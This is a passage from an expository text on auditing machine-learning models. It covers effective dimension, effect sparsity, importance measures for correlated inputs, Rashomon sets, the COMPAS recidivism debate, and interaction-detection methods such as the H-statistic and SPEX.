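Calling a model low-dimensional can mean that only a few inputs matter or that inputs interact only in small groups. *Valuation of mortgage-backed securities using Brownian bridges to reduce effective dimension* (Caflisch, Morokoff and Owen, 1997) defines a kind of effective dimension for each meaning. A function has effective dimension s in the truncation sense if its first s inputs, including the interactions among them, account for at least 99% of the variance. It has effective dimension s in the superposition sense if terms that each involve at most s inputs together account for at least 99% of the variance.

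By these definitions, the four-input model has a superposition dimension of 2, because none of its interactions involves more than two inputs. Its truncation dimension is 4, because leaving out even x₂ would lose 11% of the variance.

The gap can be much wider. The mortgage securities depended on 360 inputs, one random interest rate for each month over 30 years. Caflisch and colleagues estimated that main effects alone accounted for about 99.96% of the variance in one case, which gives a superposition dimension of 1, and about 94.1% in a harder one. But this did not mean that only a few months mattered. Owen (2017), in *Effective dimension of some weighted pre-Sobolev spaces with dominating mixed partial derivatives*, describes an earlier study by Paskov of ten similar securities, each of which used at least 77 of the 360 inputs. Paskov measured truncation differently, by counting how many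 of the early months he needed to get the average payout right to within 0.1%. The counts ranged from 42 to 338. They may be high partly because he had to take the months in order, whereas an auditor can put the most influential inputs first.

A model can be explained in terms of a few decisive inputs only if its truncation dimension is low. A low superposition dimension makes a model easier to plot and analyze, since an additive model, for example, is a sum of separate curves. But the explanation is still long if there are 360 curves.

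The 99% figure also comes from work unrelated to explanation. The three researchers wanted to understand why some sampling methods estimated the average value of a security so efficiently. Owen explains that if 99% of the variance comes from simple pieces that a method handles almost perfectly, the method could reduce the variance of its estimate by a factor of up to 100, an improvement too large for users to ignore. For an audit, the acceptable share depends on what the remaining 1% might contain.

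Effective dimension is hard to estimate, so analysts often report the mean dimension instead. The share of variance in pieces of order k or higher is at most (mean dimension − 1) / (k − 1), which gives a rough bound on complicated interactions. For the digit network's raw scores, whose mean dimension was at most 1.92, interactions among 100 or more pixels account for less than 1% of the variance. But with k = 2 the same bound is 92%, so even with a mean dimension just below 2, interactions could account for more of the variance than all the main effects combined. A low mean dimension also doesn't imply that only a few pixels matter.

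### Sparsity as a working assumption in experiments

Statisticians who design industrial experiments have long assumed that few effects are large. Box and Meyer (1985), in *Some New Ideas in the Analysis of Screening Designs*, call this the "postulate of effect sparsity". One of their examples is a welding experiment by the National Railway Corporation of Japan, which varied nine factors, such as the current and the drying period, in only 16 trials. That is too few trials to estimate the main effects and all 36 possible two-way interactions. The engineers assumed that only four of the interactions might matter. Their results suggested that just two factors affected the weld's average strength by more than random noise would explain.

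Box and Meyer thought it was often difficult to guess the important interactions in advance, and somewhat illogical to try before knowing which main effects were important. They preferred to assume factor sparsity, meaning that only a few factors, not yet identified, are active, and that these may interact in any way. A suitable 16-trial design can then screen 15 factors if at most two are active, eight if at most three are, or five if at most four are, and still include every combination of the active factors' settings.

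These designs assume sparsity so that a small experiment can be interpreted. The experiment cannot confirm that assumption, because with so few trials the analyst often cannot distinguish one large effect from several others that coincide. Sparsity also allows more active effects than the word suggests. Box and Meyer judged from published experiments that between 15% and 45% of effects might be active. In a model with 500 inputs, the same proportions would mean 75 to 225 active main effects, too many for a short list.

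More recent methods add assumptions about interactions. *Automated Analysis of Experiments using Hierarchical Garrote* (2024) notes that the number of possible effects can far exceed the number of trials, and draws on two principles from experimenters' experience. Effect hierarchy holds that simple effects tend to matter more than complicated ones. Effect heredity holds that an interaction is more likely to matter if the inputs involved also have main effects. The interaction between x₃ and x₄ violates both, since it is as large as the biggest main effect and neither input has a main effect. Such cases may well be rare in factories, where engineers choose the factors and understand much of the process. There is no particular reason to expect the same principles to hold when a learning algorithm combines hundreds of inputs.

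### Why a few large effects are partly arithmetic

When a chart shows a handful of inputs with much larger first-order indices than hundreds of others, some of that pattern is unavoidable, so the chart is weaker evidence for decisive inputs than it looks. The first-order indices of independent inputs are shares of a single variance and cannot sum to more than 1. At most nine inputs can therefore each account for more than 10%, at most 19 for more than 5%, and at most 99 for more than 1%. These limits apply even to a model designed to use all its inputs as fully as possible. An auditor who finds that only six of 500 inputs exceed 10% has learned very little about whether the model is unusually simple.

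Suppose a model is a sum of 505 independent effects. Five of them account for 8% of the variance each, or 40% together, and the other 500 account for 0.12% each, or 60% together. On a bar chart, each of the top five bars would be about 67 times as tall as each of the others, and most readers would wrongly conclude that five inputs control the model.

Tosh, Greengard and colleagues (2022), in *The piranha problem*, collect several general results of this kind. The name comes from the idea that a tank cannot hold many piranhas for long, because they will eat each other. The researchers were responding to studies in social science that attributed large effects on people's behavior to a great many minor influences, such as the results of football games. One of their theorems limits the squared correlations between the inputs X₁, …, Xₚ and an output y:

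Σ corr(Xᵢ, y)² ≤ λ_max

Here λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the inputs' correlation matrix and measures how much the inputs overlap. It equals 1 if the inputs are uncorrelated and rises to p if they are perfectly correlated. The squared correlations therefore cannot sum to more than 1 for uncorrelated inputs. But if every pair of 100 inputs has a correlation of 0.3, λ_max is 30.7, and each input could appear to account for 31% of the variance. The limit of nine large effects therefore doesn't hold when inputs are correlated, as they usually are in real data.

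Tosh and colleagues prove a similar limit for linear regression. With uncorrelated inputs on a common scale, at most 1/τ² coefficients can be larger than τ, so at most 11 can exceed 0.3. Another version uses mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships. A yes-or-no decision with even odds contains one bit of information, so at most ten independent inputs can each share a tenth of a bit with it.

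All these theorems relate the output to one input at a time, and they do not limit how many interactions can be important. Consider a model that multiplies 500 inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Changing any one input always reverses the output, so every total index is 1, yet every first-order index is 0. Tosh and colleagues argue that if a system contained very many potential influences, only a few could be large, and interactions might eventually overwhelm all the main effects.

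Sparsity is also only one way a model can have many inputs without its output becoming wildly unstable. Tosh and colleagues imagine 100 unnoticed stimuli that each change a person's walking speed by 13%. If the effects were independent, random combinations of them would routinely multiply or divide the speed by 1.8, which is absurd. Four things could prevent this: the effects partly cancel through interactions, they are all much smaller, there are fewer of them, or a few are large and the rest form a long tail of small ones. Only the last two resemble the claim that a few inputs are decisive, and even a long tail of small effects can add up to a large share of the total. The researchers caution that their theorems cannot be applied directly to data, so an auditor still has to measure how the influence is distributed.

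### Measuring what the remaining inputs do together

Fortunately, the auditor does not need to study the small effects one by one. The formula for the total index also works for a group of inputs. Take a random case x and make a copy x″ that keeps the values of the decisive inputs but has new random values for everything else. The unexplained share, meaning the fraction of variance left over after the best possible prediction from the decisive inputs, is

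U = E[(f(x) − f(x″))²] / (2·Var(f))

Estimating U takes two runs per pair of cases, or 2,000 runs for N = 1,000, however many inputs the model has. In the model with 505 effects, keeping the top five would give a value of 0.60, which would show that the list was inadequate. The individual total indices provide a rough check, since U lies between the largest total index among the omitted inputs and the sum of those indices.

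Choosing the inputs for the list is harder than testing it, because no ranking of single inputs always produces the best set. In the four-input model, the best pair is x₁ and x₂, which leaves 44% of the variance unexplained. A ranking by total index would choose x₁ and either x₃ or x₄, leaving 56%, because x₃ and x₄ interact and neither accounts for any variance without the other. If the list can hold three inputs, the best choice is x₁, x₃ and x₄, which leaves 11%. An analyst who built the list one input at a time would start with x₁ and x₂, see no improvement from adding x₃ or x₄ alone, and probably stop.

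It is therefore worth trying several candidate lists, including some that add inputs in pairs. The more lists an auditor tries, the more likely it is that the best result is partly due to luck, so the final estimate of U should come from cases that were not used to choose the list.

The auditor should also calculate U for the output that affects people. If the lender lists only income and debt as decisive inputs, the unexplained share is 1% for the score but 9% for the decision. Neither figure measures how the telephone input affects one group's approval rate.

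## Handling correlated inputs and equally accurate models

When inputs are independent, an auditor can divide the variance of a model's output into shares and rank the inputs by their shares. Real inputs are usually correlated, so two different lists of inputs can account for the output almost equally well, even if the model ignores every input on one of the lists.

Suppose a lender's model uses only income. It gives 70 points to applicants with high incomes and 30 to those with low incomes, and each group makes up half of the applicants. The application form also asks for a postcode, North or South, but the model ignores it, so changing the postcode never changes the score. In this population, 90% of high-income applicants live in the North and 90% of low-income applicants live in the South. Northern applicants therefore average 66 points and southern ones 34, and postcode alone accounts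 for 64% of the variance in scores.

The auditor therefore has to choose between asking which inputs the model uses and asking what can be inferred from its output. The first is the right question for explaining a refusal, because the applicant wants to know what would change the decision. The second matters if the worry is that scores divide people by neighborhood or race, regardless of the model's inputs.

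A stronger correlation makes the list of decisive inputs ambiguous. If 99.5% of each income group lived in its usual postcode, postcode alone would account for 98% of the variance. An analyst who wanted to leave less than 5% unexplained could then list either income or postcode. Postcode would give good predictions but would be useless for answering what-if questions, since no applicant could gain a point by moving.

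The unexplained share also depends on how the analyst draws new values for the omitted inputs. Suppose the list in the original example contains only postcode. The unexplained share is 36% if the analyst draws new incomes from applicants in the same postcode, and 100% if they come from all applicants. The 36% figure reflects how well postcode predicts the score, and the 100% figure arises because the model doesn't use postcode.

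### Shuffling an input

The most common way to find out what a model uses is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests (models that average many decision trees). The analyst measures the model's error, shuffles one input among the cases, and measures the error again. The increase in error is the input's importance. An auditor who doesn't know the true outcomes can instead compare the model's outputs before and after the shuffle. In the example, shuffling postcode changes nothing, which is the correct answer to the first question.

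But shuffling also creates cases that could not exist. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) give the example of a medical model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy values tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The training data had no pregnant men, so the model's predictions for them are more or less arbitrary.

Hooker and Mentch tested how much this matters on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. The first five inputs had equal weights, so shuffling should have ranked them equally, but the first two had a correlation of about 0.9. With 2,000 cases, shuffling ranked this correlated pair above the other three in both random forests and small neural networks, and often above an input with a 20% larger weight. In linear models, it ranked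 the inputs correctly.

A simpler simulation shows where the error comes from. The outcome depends on x₁ alone, but x₂ closely tracks x₁, so all the training cases lie near a diagonal line. Shuffling x₂ produces cases far from that line, such as one with a high x₁ and a low x₂. Each tree in the forest predicts a new case by averaging the training cases in the same region. Because no training cases are close to the shuffled one, some trees average cases from the high end of the diagonal and others from the low end. The prediction therefore changes with x₂, although the outcome does not.

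This is a smaller problem for an auditor than for a scientist. The forest gives the scientist a false picture of the outcome, but the auditor is studying the forest itself, which does respond to x₂ in such cases. The auditor would still be wrong to conclude that x₂ makes a difference to people who actually apply. A result of zero is therefore easier to interpret than a positive one. If repeated shuffling leaves every output unchanged, the model almost certainly ignores the input. If outputs change, the auditor should check whether they still change when each applicant's value stays within the range found among similar applicants.

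### Conditional importance and retraining

Conditional importance avoids impossible cases by drawing the new value from cases that match on all the other inputs. In the lending example, this means replacing a northern applicant's income with that of another northern applicant. Most northern applicants have high incomes, so the score rarely changes, and the importance of income falls from 100% to 36% of the variance. Postcode could have predicted the other 64%, but its own importance is still zero.

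This measure can hide the only input a model uses. If postcode tracked income perfectly, every replacement income would equal the original, and both inputs would have a conditional importance of zero.

Another option is to remove or shuffle an input, train a new model, and measure how much accuracy falls. Hooker and Mentch prove that for linear models, retraining and conditional importance give roughly the same ranking. Both multiply the square of an input's weight by the part of its variance that the other inputs cannot predict, whereas shuffling without retraining uses all of its variance. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of the variance remains, so the importance of each falls by about four-fifths even though its weight is unchanged.

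The method used to rank inputs can change which ones an analyst keeps. Hooker and Mentch used 14 inputs to predict hourly bicycle rentals. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled its values and low when they also retrained the model, presumably because the data include a separate "feels-like" temperature. They warn that an analyst who screened inputs by shuffling might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which could have harmed later work.

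Retraining without an input tests whether a model could predict well without it, so the result describes the data and the learning method more than the deployed model. A lender can use it to decide which questions to remove from a form, but not to explain last week's refusals. For correlated inputs, the most reliable check that Hooker and Mentch know of is to remove or shuffle both inputs in a pair together and then retrain, because measuring inputs one at a time doesn't show what a pair contributes jointly.

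### Sharing the credit

Shapley effects divide the whole variance among the inputs, including the part they share. Art Owen proposed the approach in 2014, and Song, Nelson and Staum later developed it for correlated inputs. It borrows a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work:

1. Put the inputs in a random order.
2. Reveal their values one at a time, and record how much each one adds to the share of variance that the revealed inputs can predict.
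3. Average each input's contribution over all possible orders.

If income comes first, it adds 100% and postcode adds nothing. If postcode comes first, it adds 64% and income adds the remaining 36%. Averaging the two orders gives 68% for income and 32% for postcode. The shares always sum to 100%, which makes them easy to report, but here postcode gets almost a third of the credit even though the model never uses it. The calculation also takes a lot of computation. Ten inputs already have 1,024 possible subsets, so with hundreds of inputs an analyst has to sample the orders, and each step requires an estimate of how the inputs depend on one another.

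It is also possible to adapt the split into main effects and interactions. Hooker and Mentch describe a version that Hooker proposed in 2007, which looks for the functions that minimize

∫ (f(x) − f₁(x₁) − f₋₁(x₋₁))² p(x) dx

Here f₁ depends only on the first input, f₋₁ depends on all the others, and p(x) is how common each combination of inputs is among real cases, so impossible combinations get no weight. In the lending example, income gets the whole effect and postcode gets none, unless the two are perfectly correlated. Then any division of the effect fits equally well. The main difficulty is estimating p(x), because the estimate is likely to be inaccurate when there are many inputs.

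Even a perfect estimate would not determine how to divide the variance between correlated inputs. Suppose another model adds equal numbers of points for a high income and a northern postcode. The two tend to occur together, and their covariance makes up 44% of the variance in scores, but giving half of that share to each input is a convention.

The results for the original model, as shares of variance, are as follows.

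| Measure | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Permutation importance | 1.00 | 0 |
| Conditional importance | 0.36 | 0 |
| Shapley effect | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Decomposition for dependent inputs | 1.00 | 0 |

Permutation importance and the decomposition suit the question of what the model uses, provided the auditor checks for unrealistic cases. The first-order index suits the question of what the output reveals. An auditor can calculate it even for characteristics the model never receives, such as race, if the records include them. Conditional importance measures what an input adds to the others. A Shapley effect is a compromise that answers neither question directly.

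Importance measures can give extremely different results when inputs are correlated. Suppose a model uses one input, and the data also contain nine exact copies of it. First-order indices attribute 100% of the variance to each of the ten inputs, Shapley effects attribute 10% to each, and conditional importance attributes nothing to any. Only permutation importance identifies the input the model uses. A claim that "ten inputs matter equally" or that "no input matters much" could therefore describe a model that depends on only one input.

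### Equally accurate models

Even a perfect analysis of one model may not apply to another that predicts just as well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure how far such models can differ.

They begin with model reliance, which is the model's expected error after shuffling an input divided by its error before. A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the input, and a value of 2 means that shuffling doubles the error. They then define the Rashomon set, which contains every model of a given type whose expected error is at most ε above that of a reference model:

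R(ε) = { f : error(f) ≤ error(f_ref) + ε }

Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance found in this set.

For example, suppose two credit bureaus report the same figure for every applicant. The outcome the lender wants to predict equals this figure, which has a variance of 1, plus random noise with a variance of 0.25. The lender's model puts a weight of w on the first bureau's figure and 1 − w on the second's. Every choice of w between 0 and 1 gives the same predictions for real applicants, with an expected squared error of 0.25. Shuffling the first bureau's figures adds 2w² to the error, so the model's reliance on them is 1 + 8w². This ranges from 1, when the model uses only the second bureau's figure, to 9, when it uses only the first's.

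A high lower limit means that every good model of this type relies heavily on the input, while a low upper limit means that none does. If the range is wide, as it is here, a model's accuracy doesn't show which inputs it uses. An auditor who can run the deployed model should measure its reliance directly. The range is more useful when the model is secret, or when the question is whether its owner could have done without an input. The range also depends on the type of model and on ε, and because it is calculated by shuffling inputs, it can reflect impossible cases. Fisher and colleagues showed how to calculate it for linear and some more flexible models, but left neural networks as an open problem.

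More recent work lists many near-optimal models and examines them together. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the importance ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 near-optimal trees. On a diabetes data set, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.71 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). The correlation was only 0.02 on the "anneal" data set and −0.22 on "bank", so in those two cases the best tree's ranking did not reflect the ranking from the larger set.

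The top five inputs were more stable than the full ranking. For "anneal", the two top-five lists had an overlap of 0.8, where 1 means identical lists, even though the correlation between the full rankings was close to zero. For "bank", the overlap was only 0.4, but using the best 100 trees instead of one raised it to 1.0. These results give some support to the idea of a short list and suggest that an analyst can make it much more dependable without finding every good model. However, the trees were at most four levels deep, and larger models may agree less.

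*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) applies a similar approach to 1,000 near-optimal models of synthetic data, each limited to ten of 1,000 inputs. Many of the inputs were strongly correlated, and input 599 appeared where input 600 might have been expected. The two had similar importance scores, so they were nearly interchangeable. One of the paper's summaries is the share of good models that include each input, which is easy to understand but can mislead when inputs are interchangeable. If half the models use one input and half use its near-copy, each has a share of 50%, even though every model needs one of them, so it helps to count such pairs together.

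Variable importance is harder to assess when some relevant variables were never recorded. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) considers this problem when there are also many models of nearly equal accuracy. Researchers who tried to explain COMPAS, a tool whose workings are secret, faced both problems.

### COMPAS and the two-feature rule

COMPAS, developed by Northpointe (now equivant), is a commercial system that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), COMPAS had assessed more than a million offenders since 1998. Most outside analyses use records that the news organization ProPublica collected in 2016 from Broward County, Florida.

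Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, found that a linear rule using only age and the number of previous convictions was nearly equivalent to COMPAS "with its 137 features". Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that COMPAS correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years in 65.4% of cases, and a rule with seven features did so in 66.6%. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) puts the two-feature rule at 67%. A later replication, *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, found 65% accuracy for COMPAS and 68% for its own statistical model on the same data.

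None of these accuracy figures is impressive. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that a data-processing mistake had raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, with little effect on the accuracy figures. At the corrected rate, a rule predicting that nobody would reoffend would be right 63.8% of the time. Accuracy is a crude measure, because such a rule could not separate high-risk defendants from low-risk ones. But the best available predictions are weak enough that it isn't surprising two features can match them.

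The vendor, equivant, disputed the figure of 137 inputs in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, which puts the number at six and explains that most of the other items are used to assess an offender's needs, not to calculate the risk score. Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who had no ties to the company, agree in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that relatively few of the items contribute to the score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, count as many as 26 inputs for the score that predicts violent crime.

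The counts of six and 26 are probably compatible. The published formula for the violence score has five terms: current age, age at first arrest, and three subscales covering violence (nine questionnaire items), noncompliance (five), and work and education (twelve). The subscales use 26 items in total. The vendor presumably counted terms like these to get six. So the difference in size from the two-feature rule is much smaller than 137 to two, and the size of a model depends partly on whether the analyst counts the answers or the scales built from them.

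The vendor also suspected that Dressel and Farid had developed and tested their rule on the same data, which would exaggerate its accuracy. The effect is unlikely to be large, because the rule has only two weights and the data contain thousands of records. A fairer complaint is that all the records came from one county, so the rule might do worse elsewhere.

### Replacing a model and explaining it

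The two-feature result is good evidence that Broward County could have replaced COMPAS with a far simpler tool without losing accuracy, but it is not evidence that COMPAS itself depends on age and previous convictions. The accuracy figures compare each tool's predictions with what defendants later did, whereas an explanation of COMPAS has to predict COMPAS's scores.

Two tools with similar accuracy can disagree about many people. COMPAS is wrong about 35% of defendants and the two-feature rule is wrong about 33%, so they would disagree in 68% of cases if they were never wrong about the same person. The real figure is surely much lower, but finding it requires comparing their predictions directly. This comparison measures faithfulness, which is how well a simple stand-in predicts the model's outputs. Even a very faithful stand-in might use different inputs from the model. For example, postcode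 can predict the score of a model that uses only income.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tried to work out how COMPAS actually uses age. They had scores and partial records but could not run the model on altered cases, so they reasoned as follows:

1. The documentation describes the score as a sum of separate terms. Only the two age terms can lower it.
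2. At most ages, someone in the data should have the lowest possible value on every other term, such as a person with no criminal history before the current arrest.
3. The lowest score at each age should therefore trace the effect of age alone.
4. If the documentation is right that this effect is linear, the lowest scores should form a straight line.

Both scores fell with age, but more slowly at older ages. Each extra year lowered the general score by about 0.056 up to age 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that. The violence score fell by 0.205 a year up to age 22 but by only 0.025 a year after 48.

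This inference is stronger than an ordinary regression on the available features, which would attribute to age the effects of any missing inputs correlated with it. But it depends on step 2, which Rudin and colleagues could not fully check because they had none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. Still, the reply from the vendor, Northpointe, makes the main finding more credible. According to Rudin and colleagues, Northpointe called the published equation an informal description and considered "appropriate variable transformations" beyond the scope of its guide. It did not insist that the effect of age was linear.

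Another finding held up less well. Rudin and colleagues suggested that COMPAS might depend only weakly on criminal history, because criminal history explained little of the score that remained after they subtracted the effect of age. Northpointe pointed out that the researchers had counted charges, while COMPAS counts arrests. When the researchers repeated the analysis with arrests, they found a somewhat clearer relationship between criminal history and the remaining score.

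### What the COMPAS evidence shows about race

ProPublica used a regression to argue that black defendants received higher scores than white defendants with similar ages and criminal histories. Rudin and colleagues reproduced the result but rejected the conclusion. The regression assumed a linear effect of age, and black defendants in the data tended to be younger. The estimated effect of race could therefore have included part of the age effect that a straight line missed. After they subtracted their age curve, adding race to a random forest reduced its typical error only from 0.533 to 0.524. For every model with race, they found one without it that was almost as accurate.

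This undermines ProPublica's argument but does not show that COMPAS is free of racial influence. The missing items on work, education and substance use could be correlated with race, and much of the score remained unexplained.

Fisher and colleagues studied the same question using model class reliance. They searched a broad class of models for those that predicted COMPAS scores well while relying as much, or as little, as possible on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion is justified only if at least one good model in the class relies on these inputs to the same degree as COMPAS, which nobody outside the company can verify. An input can also do harm without being dominant, as the telephone input did in the earlier loan example.

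The two-feature result also does not show that either tool is fair. *Biases in Predicting Recidivism* repeats ProPublica's finding that COMPAS flagged 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23% of white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Chicago Policy Review describes the two-feature rule as almost identical to COMPAS in both bias and accuracy, although the rule did not use race.

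equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejects the charge of racial bias. Its defenders have a serious argument, because a given COMPAS score corresponded to similar reoffending rates for black and white defendants, as *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) confirms. If a tool has this property and the groups reoffend at different rates, some of its error rates must differ. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend and 30 of 100 in group B. A tool catches 60% of reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. It then flags 50 people in A, of whom 20 do not reoffend, and 30 in B, of whom 12 do not. The false-alarm rate is 20 out of 50 in A, or 40%, but only 12 out of 70 in B, or 17%.

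Choosing between these standards of fairness requires judging which errors matter most, which can't be determined from a list of decisive inputs. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based only on age was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's standard.

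## Searching for interactions among many inputs

A total index can show that an input acts through interactions, but not which other inputs are involved. Checking every combination soon becomes impossible, since a model with 1,000 inputs has 499,500 pairs, about 166 million triples and about 41 billion groups of four. The same problem arises when explaining a single answer from a language model, because every word of the prompt is an input and a long prompt can contain 1,000 words.

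The oldest methods test one pair of inputs at a time and assume little about the model. The newest can handle 1,000 inputs or more, but only by assuming that few interactions are large.

### Testing pairs

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, introduced the H-statistic, which compares the joint effect of two inputs with the sum of their separate effects. It uses partial dependence, the model's average output when an analyst fixes one or two inputs and lets the others take the values found in the data. For inputs j and k,

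H²ⱼₖ = Σ (PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ)² / Σ PDⱼₖ²

Here PDⱼₖ is the partial dependence on both inputs together, PDⱼ and PDₖ are the partial dependences on each input alone, and the sums run over the cases in the data. Each function is first shifted to average zero. The result is 0 if the two effects add up and 1 if the joint effect is all interaction, as with the term and purpose of the loan in the earlier example.

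According to the textbook chapter *Feature Interaction*, testing one pair of inputs can take up to 2N² model runs for N cases. With 1,000 cases that is two million runs, so testing every pair among 1,000 inputs could take about a trillion. A more practical search starts with a second version of the statistic, which measures the interaction between one input and all the others together, and then tests only the pairs among inputs that score highly. If 40 inputs remain, there are 780 pairs to test.

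The second version takes up to 3N² runs per input, but it can be estimated with fewer runs when inputs are independent. In that case, subtracting the separate effects leaves only the interactions that include input j, so the statistic equals the total index minus the first-order index. An auditor who has already estimated both indices needs no further runs.

The pairwise statistic can mislead because it is a ratio. Suppose the earlier four-input model also contained the term 0.01·x₅·x₆. This pair would have an H² of 1, the same as x₃ and x₄, although its interaction has only a ten-thousandth of the variance. This may explain a result in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018). On a standard set of simulated data, the H-statistic missed the real interaction between the first two inputs and gave the highest scores to two pairs of inputs that had no effect on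 the outcome. The fitted model probably contained slight, accidental effects of these inputs, and dividing by a tiny joint effect made them look large. *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models* (2021) uses only the numerator, which reduces such false alarms and gives a result in the same units as the output.

There is also no agreed threshold for a strong interaction. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that the H-statistic can exceed 1, becomes unstable when analysts use a sample of cases to save time, and has no significance test that works for every kind of model. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) points out that, because the H-statistic is calculated from partial dependence, it shares the weakness that partial dependence and shuffling have when inputs are correlated.

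### Interactions within a single case

The H-statistic describes a population, so to explain a single output, analysts mask parts of that one case instead. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Her acting never fails to impress". A review classifier should recognize this as praise, but removing either "never" or "fails" turns it into criticism.

Suppose the model gives the following scores, where positive numbers mean praise.

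| | "fails" kept | "fails" masked |
|---|---|---|
| "never" kept | +3 | −2 |
| "never" masked | −2 | +1 |

On average, keeping "never" raises the score by 1 point, and so does keeping "fails". A method that gives each word a single score would therefore list both as mildly positive, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the model treats "fails" as a positive word. Kang and colleagues found much the same problem with real methods of this kind.

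Interaction indices measure the joint effect. For a pair of inputs, they start from this difference:

(both kept) − (first only) − (second only) + (neither)

In the example it is 3 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 8. When the sentence has other words, the difference can depend on which of them are also masked, so an index averages the difference over many masks. The Banzhaf index gives every mask the same weight, while the Shapley index gives the same total weight to each number of words kept. Faith-Shap fits scores for inputs and combinations so that their sum predicts the masked outputs as closely as possible. SHAP-IQ estimates several such indices from a sample of masks.

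Methods of this kind assign a score to every combination of inputs up to a chosen size, so the number of scores grows quickly as inputs are added. With combinations of up to three, 20 inputs require 1,350 scores and 1,000 inputs require about 167 million. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit at about 20 inputs, although in their tests they could calculate pairwise indices for passages of up to 63 words.

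### Writing the output as parity terms

Methods that go further use a version of the Fourier transform. Give each input the value +1 if it is kept and −1 if it is masked. With a for "never" and b for "fails", the four scores above are exactly

f = 0.5·a + 0.5·b + 2·a·b

The product a·b is a parity term. It equals +1 when an even number of its inputs are masked and −1 when the number is odd. Any function of n masks can be written as a weighted sum of such terms, with one term for each of the 2ⁿ sets of inputs:

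f(m) = Σ F(T)·χ_T(m)

Here m is a mask, T is a set of inputs, χ_T is the parity of that set, and the coefficient F(T) is the average of f·χ_T over all masks.

The squared coefficients are also variances. Suppose an analyst masks each input independently with probability one half. Each weighted parity term then averages zero over any of its own inputs, so it is one of the pieces in Sobol's split, with the masks as the inputs. Its variance is F(T)², because the parity is always +1 or −1. The pieces are uncorrelated, as before, so their variances add up:

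Var(f) = Σ F(T)², summed over every set T except the empty one.

An interaction's share of the variance is F(T)² divided by Var(f), and an input's total index is the sum of these shares over every set that contains it. For "never fails", the variance is 0.25 + 0.25 + 4 = 4.5, and the interaction accounts for 89% of it. An explanation limited to single words could predict at most the other 11%.

These shares describe masked versions of one sentence. To describe a credit model across its applicants, an auditor would have to repeat the analysis for a sample of them or calculate the global indices directly.

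### How SPEX finds the large terms

Calculating 2ⁿ coefficients one by one is impossible for n = 1,000. Kang and colleagues' method, SPEX (Spectral Explainer), assumes that only a few coefficients are large and that each of these involves only a few inputs. It finds them with techniques developed for correcting errors in digital messages.

The first technique deliberately combines terms. If an analyst always masks "never" and "fails" together, there are only two outputs, +3 and +1. Their average is 2, the sum of the constant (0) and the interaction (2). Half their difference is 1, the sum of the two single-word coefficients. Two runs are therefore enough to calculate two sums that cover all four terms. If only one term in each sum were large, the sum would be a good estimate of that term's coefficient, but the analyst would still need to find out which term it was.

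SPEX does this on a larger scale:

1. Choose eight random groups of inputs. Flip each possible combination of groups between kept and masked, which gives 2⁸ = 256 masks, and run the model on each.
2. Transform the 256 outputs into 256 sums. All 2ⁿ terms fold into these sums, and a term's place depends on whether it shares an odd or even number of inputs with each group.
3. Flip one further set of inputs in all 256 masks and run them again. A term changes sign if it shares an odd number of inputs with that set. Repeating this with other sets gives each term a pattern of signs.
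4. Decode the pattern in each sum to identify its largest term. The sets come from an error-correcting code, so the decoder can succeed even if small terms in the same sum have reversed some of the signs.
5. Do all this with three independent groupings. After identifying a term in one grouping, subtract it from the other two, which may leave another term alone in its sum. Continue until nothing new appears.
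6. Add up the terms found. The result is a short formula that stands in for the model on masked versions of this case.

The number of runs is about

C·2ᵇ·t·log₂ n

where C is the number of groupings, b is the number of groups in each, and t controls how large a term the decoder can identify and how many wrong signs it can correct. Kang and colleagues used C = 3, b = 8 and t = 5. For 1,000 inputs the formula gives about 38,000 runs, and the exact number was 43,008. Cost grows slowly with length, since inputs of 12 to 36 words already needed 21,504 runs. For very short inputs the method is wasteful. It needed 16,128 runs for 8 to 11 words, although 11 words have only 2,048 possible masks.

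Raising b by one doubles both the computation required and the number of sums, which makes large terms more likely to fall into separate sums. Raising t helps with larger interactions, because the basic decoder is certain to succeed only if the number of inputs in the term plus the number of wrong signs is at most t. With t = 5, it is certain to recover a five-way interaction only if no signs are wrong, although SPEX also uses a more flexible decoder that can sometimes recover the interaction despite errors.

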